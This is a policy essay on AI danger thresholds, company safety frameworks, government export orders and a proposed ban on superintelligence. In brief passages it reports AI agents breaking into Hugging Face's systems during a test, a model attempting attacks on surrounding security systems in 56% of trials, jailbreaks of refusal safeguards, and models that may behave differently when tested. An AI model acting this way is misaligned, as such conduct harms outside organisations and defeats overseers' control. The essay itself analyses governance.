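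The division between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, general AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, which gives more people access to specialised tools. A regulator who tested the agent without those tools could underestimate what its users can do, and the design model, tested alone, would still score nothing.

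RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI. It recommends combining restricted access to models with screening of the materials people order, detection of misuse and deterrence. Screening orders can work even when no test has identified the model the buyer used.

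## Developers' own danger thresholds

Several leading developers already tie stronger safeguards to signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their safety policies name a dangerous ability, describe how the company will look for it, and set out what must happen if a model has it. This approach is the main alternative to treating a test score as a sign of AGI, and it lets a company or regulator act without first deciding how general a model is.

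METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Nine included capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must add protections. Eight described conditions for halting development.

### How two companies word their thresholds

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. For models at this level, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include programs that screen requests and answers,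 exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets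 given only a general goal.

Both definitions describe what the model could do or help someone do, without setting a score, and test results serve as evidence. The threshold therefore doesn't become obsolete when a test is saturated, but somebody has to decide what "significantly" and "many" mean. METR notes that two companies, xAI and Magic, rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Magic's policy, for example, was to prepare full tests for dangerous abilities once a model scored 50% on a programming test. Outsiders can check a rule like that more easily, but it has all the weaknesses of the benchmark it uses.

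Both companies fix a baseline year for some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes access to nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Without a fixed year, a series of small improvements could add up unnoticed. If each of five models made a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, each step would look modest, but the fifth model would make success about 7.6 times as likely as at the start (1.5^5).

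The companies also choose which harms to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 1047 would have counted cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage. OpenAI defines High and Critical levels for a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability. It puts help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on a separate list for further research.

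### When the tests no longer settle the question

At first, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It dropped that approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Its staff then had to use all the evidence to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold.

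Anthropic had planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In the same revision, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify them. Reaching that level would now prompt more testing and speed up work on the safeguards, but would not make them mandatory. If a legislature had copied the 2023 threshold into law, the law could have required stronger safeguards for models that Anthropic no longer thought needed them.

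In 2025 both companies took precautions without proof that their models had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with ASL-3 protections. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards by June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

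The formula from earlier supports these decisions. If needless filters do 1 unit of harm by blocking legitimate questions, and filters on a dangerous model prevent 50 units, the company should add them whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Both decisions may have been false alarms, since the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear benefit on its main measure. Even so, the products stayed available, though biologists lost some answers and the companies paid for extra security.

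A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger will eventually apply the same safeguards to every new model, so the threshold will no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic was approaching this point with its threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published an analysis of how the model might sabotage the company's work and what would prevent that.

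The wording of the research threshold has been just as troublesome. Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if leading models normally improve each year by as much as they would from a ninefold increase in training resources, doubling the speed would mean two years of progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

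Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The definition now makes clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. No benchmark can measure that difference, because it depends on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without the tools.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

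On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It based this conclusion on a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour wherever the model acted as an agent.

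OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score couldn't show the limit of its abilities, and OpenAI was also concerned that the training data might have included material from the test (contamination). OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

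Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These demonstrations are much better evidence than the perfect score, because they closely match the act the threshold describes. They still left room for judgement, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and the framework does not specify how many successes are enough. A less cautious company could have rated the same results High.

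When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited use of the model for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later (*Safety overview*, 2026). A halt triggered by Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have kept the whole model from everyone.

In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers and monitors high-risk accounts, so an attacker would have to get past those too. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work on defence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face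 breach*, estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It had put new security requirements in place by then, so it may well have satisfied the rule about halting development. But OpenAI itself decided when to declare Astra Critical, which safeguards that level required, and whether they were good enough. A law could give at least one of those decisions to someone else.

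### A simulated attack on a company network

Government testers can provide an outside check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Many security benchmarks consist of separate puzzles, but here a model has to use what it gains at one step to reach the next, as a real intruder would. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

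A model's success rate on a long attack can rise abruptly as it becomes slightly more reliable at each step. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and the steps are independent, it will finish the attack only 3% of the time. At 96% per step it will finish 27% of the time, and at 98% just over half the time. A legal cut-off based on complete attacks would therefore give little warning. The average number of steps completed would show progress sooner.

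Ten attempts are also too few for a precise cut-off, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies more to poorly protected companies than to well-defended ones. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

Despite these limits, a regulator would learn more about cyber danger from this exercise than from a general benchmark. The exercise is also easier to repeat than a biological trial, because testers can run the same attack on every new model, while the laboratory trial took months to produce results. Danger thresholds may therefore work better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

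### Promises that a company can rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research on leading models.

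Under the new policy, Anthropic promises delays in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

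thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it was better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI is probably right about what Anthropic should have done once it no longer meant to keep the promise. But thezvi's complaint matters more to a legislature deciding whether to rely on voluntary policies, because competition is strongest just when a pause would be most expensive.

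A law would reduce that problem by also binding competitors within its reach. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

OpenAI's framework has similar weaknesses. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on ailabwatch, says the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Constantin reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI may have learned things from Astra that justified a revision, but a company has an obvious conflict of interest when it changes a rule while its own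 product is near the threshold.

The law now slightly limits this freedom. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to align its practices with Californian and EU requirements. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes, calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies still choose most of their own thresholds under both the California law and the Code.

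### Working backwards from acceptable risk

A capability threshold alone does not show how much danger the people who set it were willing to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deciding that first. A risk threshold is the maximum likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will tolerate. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

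Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. If an attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is one death a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm, although a government might reasonably worry more about it. Risk thresholds therefore often set different limits for different severities.

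Koessler and colleagues don't think companies can estimate AI risks reliably enough to base decisions mainly on them. They suggest using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds instead:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to the harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

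The company would then mainly test for the ability. Suppose a government accepts an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that someone carries out a certain biological attack. Fifty people a year try, and without AI each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If a model multiplies that chance by u, the extra risk is about

50 × (u − 1) / 1,000,000,

which reaches the limit when u is 3. The capability threshold would therefore be a model that triples an attacker's chance of success. If filters kept nine out of ten attackers from using the model, the threshold would rise to 21.

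These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. If each attacker's original chance were 1 in 100,000, the threshold without filters would fall from 3 to 1.2. The laboratory trial's estimate of uplift ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, which is entirely below 3 but includes 1.2. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows which assumptions people disagree about.

Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company with a product to sell to decide later that the risk is acceptable. The company could still produce an artificially low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, and they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not dictate them.

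### What experts think of thresholds

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how such limits should work. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

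| Statement, shortened | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds difficult to set and apply | 1.21 |
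| Panels of companies, governments and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Training compute should define some thresholds | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts favored safeguards much more strongly than pauses, though support for a pause rose to 0.83 if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Support for deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds was lukewarm, at 0.56. The average response was zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

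People from companies were less willing to involve regulators. They gave a score of 0.50 to the idea that a developer should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. At most about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they were. The answers also predate the decisions on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. Still, respondents objected most strongly to letting companies set thresholds alone, which is largely what happened in those three cases.

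### Counting incidents as well as abilities

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while taking a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were involved, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased one. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical. The breach depended on how the models behaved and how well OpenAI had isolated the test, which a measure of ability does not cover. For models rated High, OpenAI's framework already required protections against misbehavior in large-scale internal use, so a correct rating alone could not have prevented the breach.

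After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve security and monitoring. A law could require a similar pause. If a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, its developer would have to stop comparable work until an outside reviewer had approved the repairs. This rule would not rely on a test score as a proxy for danger, because it would apply after a model had already done something dangerous.

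Developers can also use incidents to improve tests. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

An incident trigger comes too late for a harm as severe as a pandemic, and a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If 30 models ran for a year without a serious incident, the yearly risk for each could still be as high as about 10%. Developers would also have a reason to describe incidents as minor, so the penalties for concealment would need to far outweigh the burden of reporting promptly. California and the EU already require reports of serious incidents, and either could add an outside review without choosing a new measure of ability.

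## Stopping a model without naming a test: the Fable 5 order and the superintelligence bill

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable public model for about 18 days. The order was not based on a benchmark score or a compute threshold. Three months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human ability, and their definition doesn't specify a test either. Officials who may weigh any evidence can avoid the faults of a single benchmark, but developers then have to guess what the officials will decide.

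### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in early June. Both use the same underlying technology. Mythos has fewer restrictions and is meant for specialised work, while Fable has extra guardrails to make it suitable for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that experts think Mythos can exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace.

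On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

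To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order still allowed to use them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

The government cited national security. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said it received no specific details but understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable. Gold reports that the warning came from Amazon, which believed the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that other companies raised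 the same concern.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said its own review had found only a few relatively minor vulnerabilities, none of which could defeat the safeguards by itself.

Amazon and Anthropic could both have been right. A jailbreak that works on several models does the most harm on the most capable one, so similar weaknesses in rival models don't show that Fable was as safe as they were. The important question was how much more an attacker could do with a jailbroken Fable than with any other jailbroken model. Zafar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department never explained the controls, so outsiders can't answer that question.

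The government relaxed the order in two steps. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

According to the AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic promised in return to look harder for security risks, work with the government on security for these and future models, and report malicious activity. A source told the AZB that Anthropic had also added a safeguard against the jailbreaking techniques. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose licensing if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

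### A quick response or an unpredictable one

The order makes sense as a response to an urgent and specific warning to officials from another technology company that the public could get around the guardrails of one of the world's best hacking models. Nobody could have listed that jailbreak in a statute beforehand. Officials acted within days of the release and lifted the controls once Anthropic strengthened its protections.

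On the other reading, officials used their discretion to halt useful work, and no developer could have seen it coming. Anthropic had no published rule specifying how resistant to jailbreaks a model had to be. The government's treatment of OpenAI that month did not clarify the standard. According to Gold, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, without citing a jailbreak. Reports differ on whether this was a request or an order. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

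The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The label followed a disagreement over the use of AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Geo News reports that a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. No public evidence shows that the Fable order was retaliation, but that suspicion is hard to dispel while the government keeps its reasons secret.

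The choice of remedy matters more here than whether to act at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that an 18-day halt costs Anthropic and its customers $500 million and would prevent an attack that does $20 billion of damage, if one is coming. By the formula used throughout, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack exceeds 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. Now suppose officials could instead make Anthropic immediately add a filter that costs $5 million and prevents 80% of the damage. The halt costs $495 million more than the filter and prevents an extra $4 billion of damage, so it is the better choice only if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.495/4.495, or 11%.

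The real figures are unknown, and a filter may take time to build. But the conditions for lifting the order suggest the government mainly wanted better safeguards and more cooperation. It could have demanded both, with a short deadline, before cutting off foreigners' access. Nationality was also a poor guide to danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Many of the foreigners who lost access must have been doing ordinary work.

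### What a published criterion would have changed

A cut-off on a hacking test would have addressed the wrong problem. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying abilities, so a test of those abilities would have flagged both, however well the guardrails worked. The government could then have blocked Fable even if nobody had found a jailbreak.

A law could instead require models to refuse a minimum share of forbidden cyber requests, such as 90%. OpenAI's own tests later put GPT-5.6 Sol at 59% under jailbreaks, so Sol would have failed such a rule if officials had used the same test. This gives some support to Anthropic's complaint that its rivals had similar weaknesses. But the refusal experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues showed that a model's score can change a lot with the wording of the requests. A model might also refuse 95% of requests in an official test and far fewer after somebody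 publishes a new jailbreak. A fixed test would probably have missed the jailbreak that worried Amazon, but an official with discretion could act on it.

A published standard could leave room for new evidence and still make clear to developers what counts as grounds for blocking a model. For example, the government might block a model if testers can repeatedly get past its safeguards and obtain substantially more help with an attack than other available models give, and lift the block when they no longer can. Under that standard, the point Anthropic made to the press about other models would have been a relevant defence. The company would also have known from the first day what it had to fix.

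Officials would still have to decide what "substantially more" means, and a developer might dispute every test. The standard would also let a dangerous model stay on the market whenever an equally dangerous one was already there. Restricting only the newer model would achieve little, so officials would need the power to act against both.

### A ban on AI that exceeds people

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day Astra launched and OpenAI's president welcomed "the AGI era". Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The sponsors changed their definition of the term before introducing the bill. The table compares their summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with their later release, as it appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create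 New Federal Agency*.

| Part of the definition | First summary | Release at introduction, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Included | Not mentioned |
| Other way to qualify | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

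The first wording is close to common definitions of AGI and would have covered an AI that merely matched people at many tasks. OpenAI's latest model might already have qualified, depending on which tasks counted. The later wording requires AI to be better than people at most things.

The bill also includes a temporary pause, which does use a number. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's threshold. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until that department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released.

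In the EU, a developer that reaches this figure can continue under stricter duties, but under the bill the developer would have to stop. Dozens of models have already exceeded it and none is known to have caused a catastrophe, so the pause would delay a good deal of harmless work.

The ban on modification could also hinder safety work. If it applied literally, a developer could not retrain a model to close a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported, although it might still be able to add a separate filter. The condition for ending the pause is also awkward, because a president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled.

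Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that under the bill, company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the law. The government could also seize assets and intellectual property linked to violations. Companies could face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company. The Standard adds that some people could be banned from the industry for 10 years.

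### Who would decide that a system is superintelligent

The department would enforce the ban with advice from a board of AI experts. It could inspect models, order developers to disconnect or alter them, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If prosecutors charged someone under the Act, a court would also have to decide whether the system met the definition. None of the sponsors' summaries names a test or a standard of proof.

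The experts would first have to choose which people to compare a system with. Astra beats the estimated average tester on ARC-AGI-3, and o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own fields. Neither result shows that a system outperforms the best human specialists, as chess programs have long done.

They would also have to decide what counts as a domain. With the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, an AI would have to exceed people in six to lead in "most". If another panel split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, a model strong in mathematics would lead in more domains without having changed.

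The bill's second criterion, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what its sponsors fear, but it is even harder to demonstrate because nobody can test it directly. Testers could look for parts of the ability, such as hacking well-defended systems or evading shutdown, but they would then have to argue about whether those parts together are enough to meet the criterion.

Vagueness matters more when the penalty is prison. US courts can strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause about crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges could not apply it consistently. Developers would have a similar complaint about a definition that covers AI exceeding people across most domains. They also could not be certain before training a system that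 it would fall outside the definition. The recklessness requirement would protect developers who had good reason to think their system would fall outside it, and the department could write more precise rules.

A vague boundary would lead careful developers to give up the most useful work near it, while the reckless developers who are the reason for the law would be the most likely to risk crossing it. A supporter might still defend the vagueness on the grounds that someone who risks 20 years in prison will stay well away from an uncertain boundary, which would give the sponsors the wide safety margin they want.

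### The sponsors' case and the objections to it

Sanders and Casar base their case mainly on the risk of losing control of AI. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside systems without permission, including the Hugging Face attack. His office also noted that the major AI companies had said they would pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and claimed that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. That claim is too harsh on OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, although OpenAI itself decided to resume.

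Some people inside the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, expected the present course to end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". For people with that view, banning a safe system does far less harm than missing a dangerous one, which is a reason to favour a very broad ban.

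The incidents are better evidence for the pause than for the permanent ban. They show that companies failed to contain models they already had, and requiring better containment doesn't depend on showing that a model exceeds human ability. The ban is about a future system that might resist control even if its developer had been careful.

Gary Marcus (2026) responded in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on the day of the announcement, before the full text was available. He liked much of the proposal. He supports a federal AI agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023, and thought a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for several years. But he objected that a permanent and unilateral ban went too far. The narrower definition released three weeks later does not resolve his objection, because the ban would still be permanent. The bill directs the United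 States to seek international agreements, but the ban would be unilateral until other countries joined.

A permanent ban also rests on the assumption that nobody will ever learn how to control such a system. Congress could repeal the law if someone did, but it might be slow to act, and the ban would make it hard for researchers to study the most relevant systems until then. The better argument for permanence is that an end date would give companies a reason to prepare for it instead of solving the problem.

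Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects instead that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The sponsors said in their release that models can get around restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Casar said the bill would immediately halt some of those capabilities. The article describes the bill's reach fairly, but the sponsors would reply that they mean it to cover existing AI.

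The pause is poorly suited to one of the dangers they cite, new viruses, because researchers have designed viruses with Evo 1 and Evo 2, DNA models that took too little compute to fall under it.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to make a pause and a ban their priority from the first day of the new Congress. President Trump could veto either one, and The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's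 release.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to deny it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check that figure, but it measures commercial success, which a company could achieve with a popular, harmless product.

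In October 2025 OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The terms also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still end once AGI was confirmed.

The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026 that the companies had dropped the AGI provision, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI and Microsoft Drop the AGI Clause, Restructure Their Partnership* (2026). Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, describes the new deal as even less exclusive than the old one. The companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the change, but they dropped the provision even though they were well advised and could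 have defined AGI however they liked.

If the clause had survived until September, OpenAI could have declared Astra to be AGI, and the panel would have had to rule on a claim that ARC Prize and Marcus both rejected. The panel's independence would have removed the companies' conflict of interest but would not have provided a definition of AGI.

If seven experts on a panel each have a 70% chance of judging a case correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. But if they all use the same mistaken definition, adding experts doesn't help. Panels are therefore well suited to questions with a clear answer and noisy evidence, such as whether a particular jailbreak works. They are less suited to deciding whether a system is AGI, because much of that disagreement is about what the term means.

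### Government testing with the power to block

Other proposals would have government testers examine a model for particular dangers. An early example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

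The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming by an AI system, according to Congress Docket. The bill also defines superintelligence by long-term autonomy and superhuman performance, so it still faces the problem of defining it, but testers could look for most of these dangers without settling the definition. The bill uses compute only to decide which developers must take part, as Heim and Koessler recommended.

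Anthropic has asked for the government to have a stronger power. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying, during the dispute over Fable, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill ties that power to a harm threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, while OpenAI's safety framework sets a far higher threshold for severe harm.

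A harm threshold appeals to lawmakers because it is defined by what they want to prevent. It applies regardless of whether the model is general, how it scores on puzzles or how much compute it took to train, so a small biological model and a large chatbot would be held to the same standard. The threshold also doesn't become outdated as models improve.

A law that sets a threshold for harm must also specify how likely that harm has to be. Almost any widely used software could conceivably do $1 billion of damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost large American companies $5.4 billion. A law that blocked every product with some chance of such an accident would block nearly everything. If the law blocked only products with at least a 1% chance per year, regulators would need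 estimates that nobody can yet make reliably for AI, and the dispute over benchmarks would become a dispute over the evidence for those estimates.

The size of the threshold also excludes some serious harms. If the damage must come from a single incident, as in SB 53, 200 attacks that each caused $10 million in damage would not reach it, even though they would cause $2 billion in total. A law on catastrophes may reasonably leave such attacks to the police and the courts, but then it can't replace rules about ordinary harm.

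Critics also ask who should write the rules. Sanders said that a handful of technology executives must not be allowed to "write their own rules", and a bill drafted by a company it would regulate raises the same concern. A large developer can afford federal testing more easily than a start-up, so it may gain from a strict law even if it proposes one sincerely. The Trump administration, by contrast, objects that mandatory approval would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

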